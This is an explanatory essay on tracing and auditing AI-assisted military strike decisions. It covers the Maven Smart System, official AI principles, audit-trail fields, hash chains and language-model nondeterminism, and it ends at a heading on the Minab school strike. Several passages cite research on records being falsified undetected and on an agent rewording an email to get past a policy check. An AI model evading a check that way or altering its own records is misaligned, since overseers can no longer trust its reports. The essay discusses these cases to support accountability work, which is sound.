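# Traceability and auditability of automated military decisions

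## Where automated systems enter a strike decision, and what traceability means

Traceability, in the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), means that someone can follow a decision back, link by link, to the data, software versions and people that produced it. Auditability is stronger because it also requires that someone other than the system's maker or user can check those links against evidence and a stated standard. The United States, the United Kingdom and NATO have adopted principles that promise something of this kind for the AI their forces use. These principles matter most for decisions to attack, because software now searches imagery, suggests who or what a target is and proposes a weapon. People tend to demand a record of the decision only after a strike has gone wrong, as they did when one hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

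A decision to strike is rarely one act by one person. A study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses several published military doctrines into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice these phases overlap and loop back, and the decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. A trace that starts with the order to fire therefore misses much of the decision. To trace a single strike, it helps to divide the process into smaller steps: collection, detection, identification, selection, approval, attack and damage assessment.

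### One strike, stage by stage

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, follows a fictional strike through most of these stages. "Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from first detection to destruction. In the scenario, two neighbouring countries are at war, and one country's army is watching a town in the other from which the enemy has launched attacks.

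The army first collects data on the town from satellite photographs, intercepted phone traffic and city cameras it has hacked. Software plays a part even at this stage, because no staff could log by hand every phone that enters a marked-off zone.

Detection means picking out something unusual from a mass of data. Over a month, algorithms that look for changes in satellite pictures flag twelve sites with unusual activity. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go, so the army draws a virtual fence around it. When a phone crosses the fence, an alert appears on an analyst's screen. The phone soon sends a text message, which software translates. The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away, so nobody checks the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency procedure.

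Within minutes, the software uses telecoms records to match the phone's SIM card to a thirty-year-old man named Christo. These records show who registered the card, who may not be the person carrying the phone. A scoring system then rates how likely he is to belong to the enemy army, on a scale from 1 to 10. He gets a 7, and the system classes everyone at 7 or above as a member. The rating is based on a few social media posts, the share of his online contacts who belong to the enemy army (about 20% on one platform and 30% on another), six phone calls in two weeks, and three camera sightings near a base. The analyst has three minutes to review all this, skips part of it and confirms the rating. The system writes an intelligence report, and the unit's command sends a drone based on that report.

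Selection means choosing what to attack and which weapon to use. Four people are loading objects onto trucks. The drone's software labels the objects as large boxes or crates and, from the people's size and gait, classifies them as men of military age. The analyst infers that the crates are probably connected to the recent attacks and urges a strike before the convoy leaves. Other software can advise on the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target.

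At the approval stage, an officer has the authority to order or refuse the attack. Formally, this is the most human stage, but software may have produced much of what the officer reads, as it did the report on Christo.

During the attack, software can keep the target's position up to date or show which aircraft is available. Blanchard and Bruun describe an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" that reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person already on a target list arrives at a given place. In damage assessment, software can compare images from before and after the strike and contribute to the after-action report. This can make errors harder to trace, because if the model that mistook crates for munitions also analyses the images of the wreckage, it may repeat its mistake and appear to confirm it.

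Airwars wrote the story to show how such a strike could go wrong, and chose details such as the absent translator and the three minutes for that purpose. The story is not evidence of how often real systems err, but it does show how many steps can lead to a strike. Before anyone recommends an attack, the army has relied on an anomaly flag, a fence alert, a translation, an identity match, a risk score, a machine-written report and the drone's labels. Each depended on its own data and program version. In between, people contributed only a hurried confirmation, a sign-off and an inference about crates.

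### Decision support, autonomous weapons and two kinds of data

The software in that story is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Neither needs AI in the modern sense. Older decision-support systems ran on hand-written rules, and some writers count landmines among autonomous weapons.

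Blanchard and Bruun find two main differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. First, autonomous weapons act only in the mission phase, whereas decision support can enter almost anywhere in the cycle, though they think its use for setting overall goals is still mostly an aspiration. Second, the path to harm differs. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

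How much protection that extra step gives depends on how much time and inclination the person has to question the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own reasoning, can reduce the step to a formality. The same system can also belong to either category, depending on its mode. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. If a record omits the mode, it doesn't show whether the operator or the system made the final choice.

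An investigator also needs different evidence for the two kinds of system. With an autonomous weapon, people make a general decision early. They set the types of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon applies those settings to whatever its sensors detect. The investigator works back from the sensor reading to the target profile, and then to the people who wrote the profile and switched the weapon on. With decision support, the crucial evidence is what the screen showed at a given minute and what the user did.

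In both cases the trace then splits between training data and operational data. Training data are the examples engineers used to fit a machine-learning model's behaviour before use, such as thousands of pictures labelled "truck" or "launcher". Operational data are the imagery, reports and database entries that the system receives in use. A wrong training label can slightly skew every later output, often without anyone noticing in a particular case. A wrong operational entry, such as an old record of what a building contains, may ruin one decision without affecting the rest. A model that works as intended can still give a wrong answer when the picture it receives is out of date. Operational data can also become training data, for example when an analyst's correction is used as a label for next year's model, and a careful record would have to show when this happened.

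### The Maven Smart System

The main real example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it in detail. Its sources include public demonstrations, a book by Katrina Manson, press reports, and unpublished documents from Palantir, which supplies the platform's software. Much of the public information about Maven therefore comes from its supplier.

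Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts search drone video, because the military was collecting far more than anyone could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. "Maven" now refers to a whole programme, which includes software for recognising targets and a separate platform, the Maven Smart System, that displays the software's output on one map with much other information.

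The number of data sources connected to Maven varies by command. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 in 2024, according to Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* lists the types: satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and location data. Previously, staff transferred detections by hand between separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that there had been eight or nine of these systems; *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying "six, eight, ten" in September. Merging them could help an investigator,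 because one platform can in principle keep records that used to be scattered across many. It could also hide differences in the age and reliability of sources, because a single mark on the map may combine several of them and the user sees only the mark.

The platform uses two kinds of AI. The first is a set of computer vision models, trained on millions of labelled images, that find and classify objects in satellite and drone feeds. The user's screen shows each potential target in a yellow box and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The second is a recommendation algorithm. When the user selects a potential target and asks what could hit it, the algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same interface.

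Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, are the newer addition. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants with access to their organisation's information, and build small functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. This moves the software from labelling objects towards suggesting what they mean, and an interpretation is harder to check against a photograph than a label is.

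The model behind these tools was Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon early in 2026 over limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though when CSIS wrote it was unclear which of them would reach the Maven platform. This matters for traceability because similar summaries produced months apart may come from different companies' models, and only a record of the model and version can show which one produced each summary.

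Humans still make every formal decision. According to CSIS, analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels, and in the demonstrations a user picks the target, chooses among the proposed weapons and orders the strike. It is less clear how much attention each decision gets. Stanley said in September 2026 that the platform had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, which is consistent with the 300 to 500 a day that Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites from CSIS for the period after the first three weeks. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each, but the work is shared, and Whitworth's figure doesn't show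 how many people share it or how long they look at each recommendation.

CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but the figures CSIS offers measure speed and staffing, not error. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, for example, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven has performed in the Iran war, according to Newsmax.

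Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official whom Harper quotes. Whitworth announced that from June 2026 it would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involved in disseminating it, according to a SoylentNews repost of the Tom's Hardware article. As of March this was a plan, and it covered intelligence reports rather than orders to fire. It would remove human review of some reports in the middle of the chain but keep the human check at the end.

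### Six properties and one lorry

Official documents often use two or three terms together for the properties they require of automated military systems, such as traceability and auditability, as if they meant much the same thing. The differences are easier to see in an invented example. A model labels a lorry in a drone image as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.91 out of 1. An analyst confirms the label, a commander approves the strike, and the lorry turns out to have been carrying irrigation pipes.

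Suppose the unit kept the image, the model's version number, the score, the analyst's click and the commander's order, each with a timestamp. Such a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, versions and human actions is an audit trail, and it makes the strike traceable, at least from the image onwards. If the drone went to that road because of an old database entry, the trace also needs the entry's provenance, meaning its documented origin and every change to it since.

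Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for a system's output in terms a person can understand and test. The unit with the perfect audit trail may still have no idea why the model gave pipes a score of 0.91. Conversely, engineers may know from earlier tests that this family of models misclassifies long parallel tubes as launch rails, a good explanation that is easy to test. But if the unit has deleted the image and cannot say which version of the model ran that night, nobody can show that the explanation applies to this lorry.

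Reproducibility means that running the same input through the same version with the same settings gives the same output. The engineers get 0.91 every time they feed the stored image back in, so they can reproduce the error, but they still cannot explain it. If a language model also summarised the day's reports for the commander, a second run might produce a different summary, because such models often choose their words partly at random. That step is still traceable if someone saved the original summary and its inputs, even if no one can reproduce it.

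Auditability fails in two ways that are easy to overlook. First, the full record may be on a server that only the unit and its contractor can open, so they can trace the strike but nobody else can check it. Second, an outside inspector may receive the full record but find that no one specified how high a score must be, or how long an analyst must look, before a mark counts as confirmed. The inspector can then describe what happened but has no standard for judging it.

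A process is transparent to a group of people when information about it is available to them, so calling a process transparent means little without naming the group. A ministry that publishes the model's purpose and average accuracy is being fairly transparent to the public, but the public can't use that information to check the strike on the lorry. An inspector with a security clearance might check the strike thoroughly and report in secret. That would be an audit without public transparency, which is probably what people more often hope for in military matters.

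Accountability means that an identifiable person or institution must answer for the decision and bear the consequences. This can happen without traceability. A commander may take the blame and lose the post even though the logs have been lost, but it remains unknown whether the model, the database or the analyst's haste was at fault, so the fault is still present when the next strike is planned. Nor does a flawless log guarantee accountability, since it may name six people while no rule determines which of them must answer.

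Guidance for civilian AI has begun to distinguish traceability from related terms. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity, auditability, legibility and human oversight as separate principles for AI agents.

### How the official texts word the requirement

The military principles are looser. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles for its use of AI, the third of which is "traceable". According to its *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", how it was developed and how to operate it, including with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation".

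The principle mainly requires staff to understand the capability, meaning the system as a whole, with auditable documents as a means to that. Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), an Associated Press story, described the principles as requiring that decisions made by automated systems be "traceable". That is the ordinary meaning of the word, but the official wording does not include that requirement. A programme with well-trained engineers and tidy design files could meet the principle without keeping a record of any single recommendation. The department now files the page in a historical collection, with a warning that parts of it may be out of date.

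NATO followed in 2021 with six principles, including one called "Explainability and Traceability". Under this principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures, and through "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" at NATO or national level. The emphasis has shifted from what staff know to review procedures. The principle does not specify who must be able to understand an application, or how explainability differs from traceability. A separate principle on accountability requires "clear human responsibility". NATO restated all six principles in its 2024 strategy and also applies them to autonomous systems that use AI.

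The British counterpart is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive (JSP 936) that covers every defence project that includes AI. None of its five ethical principles is called traceability; the closest is "Understanding". The ministry bases its policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", and wants everyone who works with AI to be "suitably qualified and experienced". Its early guidance for staff includes question sets for assurance and a template for a model card, a short standard document that describes a model's purpose and performance. Under the directive, compliance depends on how a system does its task, not on what the task is, so there is no list of acceptable systems. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many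 of the supporting tools are still in development.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a non-binding American initiative, has the widest membership of the four texts. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). It repeats the American list of methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation, and adds the limit that these should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", so the auditors are the armed forces' own people. A separate clause calls for training so that those who use a system or approve its use "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" and can guard against automation bias. The mention of approval is useful because it covers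 the commander as well as the analyst. The endorsing states promise the outside world only "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the declaration.

An inspector applying these texts to the strike on the lorry with the pipes would ask different questions under each. Under the American principle, the inspector would ask how well staff understood the model and would examine its design files. Under NATO's, the inspector would ask which body reviewed and validated the application. JSP 936 would prompt the inspector to ask whether a qualified person had real control over the strike, and the declaration, whether the commander had learned how such models fail. These are sensible questions, but the American principle, NATO's and the declaration do not mention the stored image, the version number, the 0.91 or the analyst's click, and nobody can trace this strike back to its source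 without them.

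## What a complete record of one decision would contain

In the example of the lorry with the irrigation pipes, the unit kept an image, a version number, a score, a click and an order. That is enough to start a trace but not to finish one. Suppose that the unit's rules also require two independent sources before anyone attacks a vehicle, and that a language model summarised the evidence for the commander. A full audit trail might then look like this, with every entry invented:

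| Field | Entry for the lorry strike |
|---|---|
| Sensor input and provenance | Drone image from 02:09:40, with camera, position and a digital fingerprint of the file; a note that the radio link compressed it once |
| Vision model | Version 4.2, the version of its training data, alert threshold of 0.80 |
| Model output | "Rocket launcher" 0.91; second choice "flatbed lorry" 0.07 |
| Language model | Name, version, settings, full prompt, the two reports it retrieved, the summary it wrote |
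| Analyst's screen | Cropped image, yellow box, the word "launcher"; no score and no second choice |
| Analyst's action | Opened the image at 02:11:02, confirmed the label at 02:11:08 |
| Commander's screen | The summary, which mentioned two reports of a launcher |
| Commander's action | At 02:16, approved one missile against one vehicle at a stated position, valid for ten minutes |
| Rules in force | Edition of the rules of engagement, that day's no-strike list, the two-source rule |
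| Result | Impact at 02:24, images taken afterwards, and a report two days later that the cargo was pipes |

Proposals for civilian AI contain most of these fields. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, suggest a common format in which every event has a time, an actor, a type and identifiers for the model, data set and deployment. Human decisions go into the same log as technical events, so an approval is recorded with the software change it permitted. The paper also suggests logging prompt templates and the settings that control text generation, because changing either can change the output while the model stays the same. For systems that keep a memory between tasks, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, add a record of each memory update.

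The record should also cover the work of the people who built the system. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) counts logging as part of traceability and applies the principle to designers and developers as well as operators. The lorry's record therefore identifies the version of the training data.

The record should also include options that people or programs rejected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by using other software) to log rejected plans. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent tries again with altered text, which a person approves. A log that contains only the last attempt makes this look like an ordinary approval.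 The investigator would likewise want to know if an analyst had rejected the lorry at 01:50 and the software had offered it again at 02:09.

The record needs separate entries for what the screens displayed, because software may hold information that it does not show. In this case, the vision model produced a second choice that the analyst never saw. A unit can save a screenshot, or save the underlying data and redraw the screen later. The screenshot is safer because redrawing works only while the old display software still runs.

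An approval must also identify what it approves. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a confirmation from a grant. A program records a confirmation in its own log when a user clicks "yes". A separate server issues a grant, which specifies what it permits, whether one action or a batch. The commander's approval resembles a grant, because it covers one missile, one position and ten minutes. If the record held only a click, nobody could show whether the commander had meant this lorry or another vehicle on the same map, and even a grant does not show what the commander understood.

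### Following the error back to its source

After the report about the pipes arrives, the investigator works backwards from the result. The missile hit the vehicle at the approved position within the ten minutes, so the crew carried out the order correctly. The commander had read a summary that mentioned two reports, which seems to satisfy the two-source rule. The investigator opens both. Report A is the automatic detection report on the drone image. Report B comes from a neighbouring unit and reads like separate intelligence, but its provenance entry lists Report A as its only source, so the commander had relied on one image counted twice.

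Next, the investigator checks why the language model received both reports. The log of settings shows that three days earlier a technician had extended the model's search to reports written by other units' software, and that a supervisor had approved the change. Without this change, the model would not have found Report B. The investigator can then search for every summary written since the change and check whether other strikes had the same flaw. If Report B had lacked its provenance entry, the investigator would have found two reports and concluded that the unit had followed its rule.

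The log also links the score of 0.91 to model version 4.2 and its training data, but it does not show why the model misclassified pipes as a launcher. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on audit trails, which establish the order of events but leave people to judge what caused what.

Real programmes may lack the links that such a search needs. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests American procurement policy on an imagined programme called "Targeting AI" and rates the policy's coverage of AI traceability as partial. After a targeting failure, the programme's team might not be able to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned training data, a compromised model or an untrusted component. Because the paper assesses policy documents, it doesn't show what records any particular targeting system keeps.

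### How a hash chain exposes later changes

The investigation also depends on nobody having edited the record after the strike. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, usually with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the file gives a different one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

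h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, h(i−1) is the previous hash and H is the hash function. A toy function can show how the chain works. Starting from a hash of 0, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record, written as a number, and keeps the last three digits.

| Record | r(i) | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score of 0.91 | 91 | 7 × 0 + 91 = 91 | 091 |
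| Analyst looked for 6 seconds | 6 | 7 × 91 + 6 = 643 | 643 |
| Commander approved at 02:16 | 216 | 7 × 643 + 216 = 4,717 | 717 |

If someone changes 6 seconds to 60 to make the analyst look more careful, the second hash should be 697, not the stored 643. The forger can replace that hash too, but then the third becomes 095 instead of 717. Once the forger has recalculated the whole chain, the log is consistent again, and only someone who recorded 717 elsewhere before the change can expose the forgery.

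The toy function is too weak for real use, because the forger could also change the approval time to 08:38 and get 717 again. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a record and still get the same result with SHA-256, the function Ojewale and colleagues use in their software.

Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. Without the third record, the chain ends at 643 and the remaining records still pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but it can detect truncation only if the checker knows from elsewhere what the latest hash should be. Digital signatures, the top level on a four-step scale of integrity that Nian and colleagues propose, let an outsider check who wrote the records. But if the unit holds its own signing key, it can still rewrite the chain and sign it again.

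If an outside body holds the latest hash, the chain proves that nobody has changed the earlier records since that body received it. It cannot prove that the records were true or complete when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with a coding assistant. They added a hash chain to its log and made the program that runs the assistant write false records. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs. A dishonest unit, or an attacker who controlled the logging system, could falsify records in the same way.

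Logs can also be incomplete without any deception. Dai and colleagues found that 19 of 28 records from one set of runs of SWE-agent, another widely used coding tool, lacked actions the model had tried to take. The tool had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. People also can't reliably detect altered records by reading them carefully. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people recognised 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched ones.

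A second log, which the program could not write to, worked far better. It recorded what passed between the program and the model, and comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks in a test environment, but the method does not depend on the task. It requires that whatever writes the first log has no control over whatever writes the second.

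Zhao illustrates this with an invented case about emails. A company claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. Its agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails, while the mail server shows four. The fourth may have bypassed the log, or a person may have sent it from the same account, so the auditor cannot decide whether the claim is true. The auditor also cannot decide when a server's log of approvals is lost, because an approval missing from the surviving records may have been in the lost ones.

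For strikes, the second record could come from the aircraft's log of weapon releases. If the targeting platform lists three approvals and the aircraft released four missiles, at least one release has no recorded approval. A single release that clearly had no approval refutes the claim that a commander approved every strike. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any unapproved release, and must match every entry in it to an approval. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

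### Running the decision again

An investigator can replay a recorded decision to check whether the system produces the same result. The investigator can also replay it with one input changed, for example by removing Report B to see whether the summary still mentions two sources.

Replay often fails because the model or the database has since changed. Suppliers update their models and may withdraw old versions, and a version number is of little use if nobody has kept that version. A database search that returned two reports in March may return five in May, so the log must hold the retrieved documents or a dated copy of the database, which would also show whether an entry was already out of date on the night of the strike.

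Even with all of this in place, a language model may write something different the second time. An operator can set the model's "temperature" to zero so that it always takes the most probable next word instead of choosing randomly. But Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that answers still varied with the type and number of graphics processors and with how many requests the computer handled at once.

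The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A language model performs a vast number of these additions, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests share a batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that batch size is the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. The text a commander reads may therefore depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, does not prevent this, because the seed does not affect the order of the additions.

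Tiny differences matter when two words are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first run's probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have", while in the second "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that word on. The researchers tested four small models in twelve hardware set-ups, using a common 16-bit number format. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for one model built for long reasoning and below 2 for the two models not built for it. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

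Higher precision slows the model down, so engineers are also trying other remedies. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) performs the additions in a set order so that different processors give the same result. *LLM-42* (2026) regularly recalculates the most recent words and goes back if the two versions differ. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* presents exact reproducibility as a solvable engineering problem, which seems right for an armed force that runs the model on its own servers. A force that uses a supplier's servers depends on the supplier to do this work.

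### Measuring completeness

Several researchers have tried to measure how complete a record is. Nian and colleagues define action coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity as the share of required fields preserved for each recorded action. If a strike involved ten relevant actions and the log contains nine, coverage is 90%. If each of those nine should have eight fields but has only six, fidelity is 75%. They also measure how many phases of the process, such as retries and approvals, appear in the record, but concede that a phase may be missing either because it never happened or because nobody recorded it.

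*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a paper on software that defends computer networks automatically, measures the share of required items available when an incident occurs. Kang, Yun and Choi use an adjustable pass mark of 0.95 and have applied the measure only to two imagined incidents. Such a pass mark can mislead. If the lorry record had twenty required items and lacked only the provenance of Report B, it would score exactly 0.95 and pass, although nobody could discover the error. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however much else the log contains.

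Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, tested three measures on a simulated warehouse robot:

- Evidence traceability is the share of factors in a decision that the log links to a sensor reading.
- Temporal continuity is 1 minus the share of time without records. A drone log that covers 57 of 60 minutes scores 0.95, even if the attack fell in the missing three.
- A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice.

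Temel reports 98.6%, 99.0% and 98.1% on these measures over 500 decisions. The 98.1% figure does not match the accompanying count of 23 decisions that could not be fully reconstructed, which would give 95.4%. Temel also set the rate of each type of failure in the simulation (3% for corrupted links, for example), so the results partly reflect those choices.

Records from existing systems did worse. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored four sets of agent records against twelve fields, with results from 0.458 to 0.833. None met the conditions for replaying a decision under altered circumstances. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), an earlier pilot by Solozobov on toolkits from six suppliers, found that a system can produce a log without recording enough to reconstruct a decision. Both samples were small, and neither included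 a weapon or a targeting platform.

### Keeping records in combat

A missile or one-way attack drone destroys its recorder along with the target. The lorry investigation would lose little evidence this way, because the detection, summary and approval all took place on servers before launch. The loss matters more for an autonomous weapon that selects its target in flight, since the sensor picture behind the attack may exist only on board. The weapon would have to transmit that picture before impact, or at least the label, score and software version.

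If jamming or terrain breaks the link, a drone can keep a hash chain on board and upload it later, but its own operators could alter the records undetected until a hash reaches someone else. If contact fails at 02:00 and returns at 05:00, they could rewrite three hours of records before uploading them. If the drone never returns, the gap in the record remains, and other material may do little to fill it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in the text agents write, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote what. It attributed more than 80% of the text correctly under normal conditions, but accuracy fell to between 21% and 25% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers.

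Decision records need fairly little storage. A record for Temel's robot takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. At that size, records of the 1,000 recommendations that Maven can reportedly generate in an hour would take at most 5 megabytes. Imagery takes far more space, but even a gigabyte for each of the 13,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck in 38 days would come to 13 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Keeping all the video that led to no strike would be much harder. Sending full images over a weak radio link would also be much harder, but a drone can send the hash of an image immediately and the image itself later.

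When several companies supply the equipment, their clocks may disagree. Suppose the image viewer records that the analyst opened the picture at 02:11:02, and another company's platform, whose clock is eight seconds slow, records the confirmation at 02:11:00. The combined log then puts the confirmation before the analyst opened the picture. Regularly recording the difference between the clocks would solve this. Hashes can also help, because a record that contains the hash of another record must have been written after it, whatever the clocks show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the task of joining the logs to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies that refuse to share their raw logs could publish signed references to individual entries, which auditors can verify without seeing the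 contents.

Finally, an enemy who captures a log may learn what the sensors can see and how the force chooses its targets. A drone can encrypt each record with a key that cannot decrypt it, while the key that can stays at headquarters. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, which is hardware that lets records flow out to a store but allows nothing back. The channel is meant to stop the AI system from altering its own records, but it would also move them off equipment that an enemy might capture. A hash reveals little about a long file, but someone could guess a short entry such as "approved" and check the guess against the hash, so the software should add random characters to the entry before hashing it.

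### Flight recorders and black boxes for robots

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares audit tools for automated systems to the "black boxes" in aircraft. An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and one for sounds in the cockpit, both built to survive a crash. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box" that would record a robot's sensor readings and internal state.

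Temel's simulated robot also records what would have changed its decision, which goes beyond ordinary flight data. In one case it detected a person 1.5 metres away and stopped, and the log recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the person had been at least 2 metres away. A targeting system could easily record that it would have raised no alert if the score had been below 0.80, but it would be much harder to list the changes to the image that would have lowered the score.

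Aircraft flight recorders are a useful model for automatic recording with a fixed list of contents, but the comparison has limits. Everyone knows that something went wrong after a plane crash, whereas a mistaken strike can look like a success until someone reports otherwise. Search teams also want to find a flight recorder, while an armed force does not want the enemy to find its records. Finally, a flight recorder covers hours, but the error behind the lorry strike began with a change of settings three days earlier. A black box on the drone would have captured the image and perhaps the missile's release, but not that change. According to the survey, an audit also needs authority and independence in addition to the collected evidence.

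### Matching the record to the consequences

One objection is that nobody can keep such detailed records in combat. Crews are short of time, communication links fail, and an extra step could delay a strike that protects their own side.

The argument about time applies mainly to records that people write themselves. Nian and colleagues report that automatically checking an agent's action against a set of rules and writing a signed, hash-chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 actions. The test used ordinary software rather than a drone under jamming, but the delay is tiny compared with the analyst's six seconds. Typing a reason would take the analyst much longer.

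Armed forces could also keep fuller records of decisions with more serious consequences. Kang and colleagues divide automatic cyber defence into three tiers: software that only advises, software that takes reversible actions, and software that takes high-impact ones. They require logging in the second and third tiers, and also formal authorisation and independent validation in the third. Temel instead varies how long full records are kept. The robot's operator keeps everything for 24 hours, then keeps full records of flagged decisions and only summaries of the rest.

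Neither scheme would have worked for the lorry strike. The report about the pipes arrived after two days, and by then the full record would have been gone under Temel's scheme unless someone had flagged the strike. The attack itself should therefore count as a flag, whether or not anyone complains. Kang and colleagues' tiers would put the vision model and the language model in the lightest category, because both only advised the person who made the decision. Most decision-support systems would fall into the same category, including those whose advice leads to an attack within minutes.

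A better scheme for targeting would set the tier by what the advice leads to. Since nobody knows which advice will lead to an attack, the unit would have to keep full records of all of it for a while. It could later delete most records of advice that didn't lead to an attack, but it should keep a random sample, including labels that analysts rejected, because nobody can tell from strike records alone how often someone caught the model's mistakes in time.

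## The Minab school strike and the tracing of intelligence data

The lorry investigation succeeded because someone had recorded where each report came from. In the real case of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, the error was in a much older item of data. American intelligence still listed the building as part of a naval base years after it had become a school, and US forces hit it with Tomahawk cruise missiles on 28 February 2026, the first day of their war with Iran. To trace this strike, an investigator has to find out where that database entry came from, who reviewed it later, and how it reached the people who chose the day's targets.

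### An unpublished investigation

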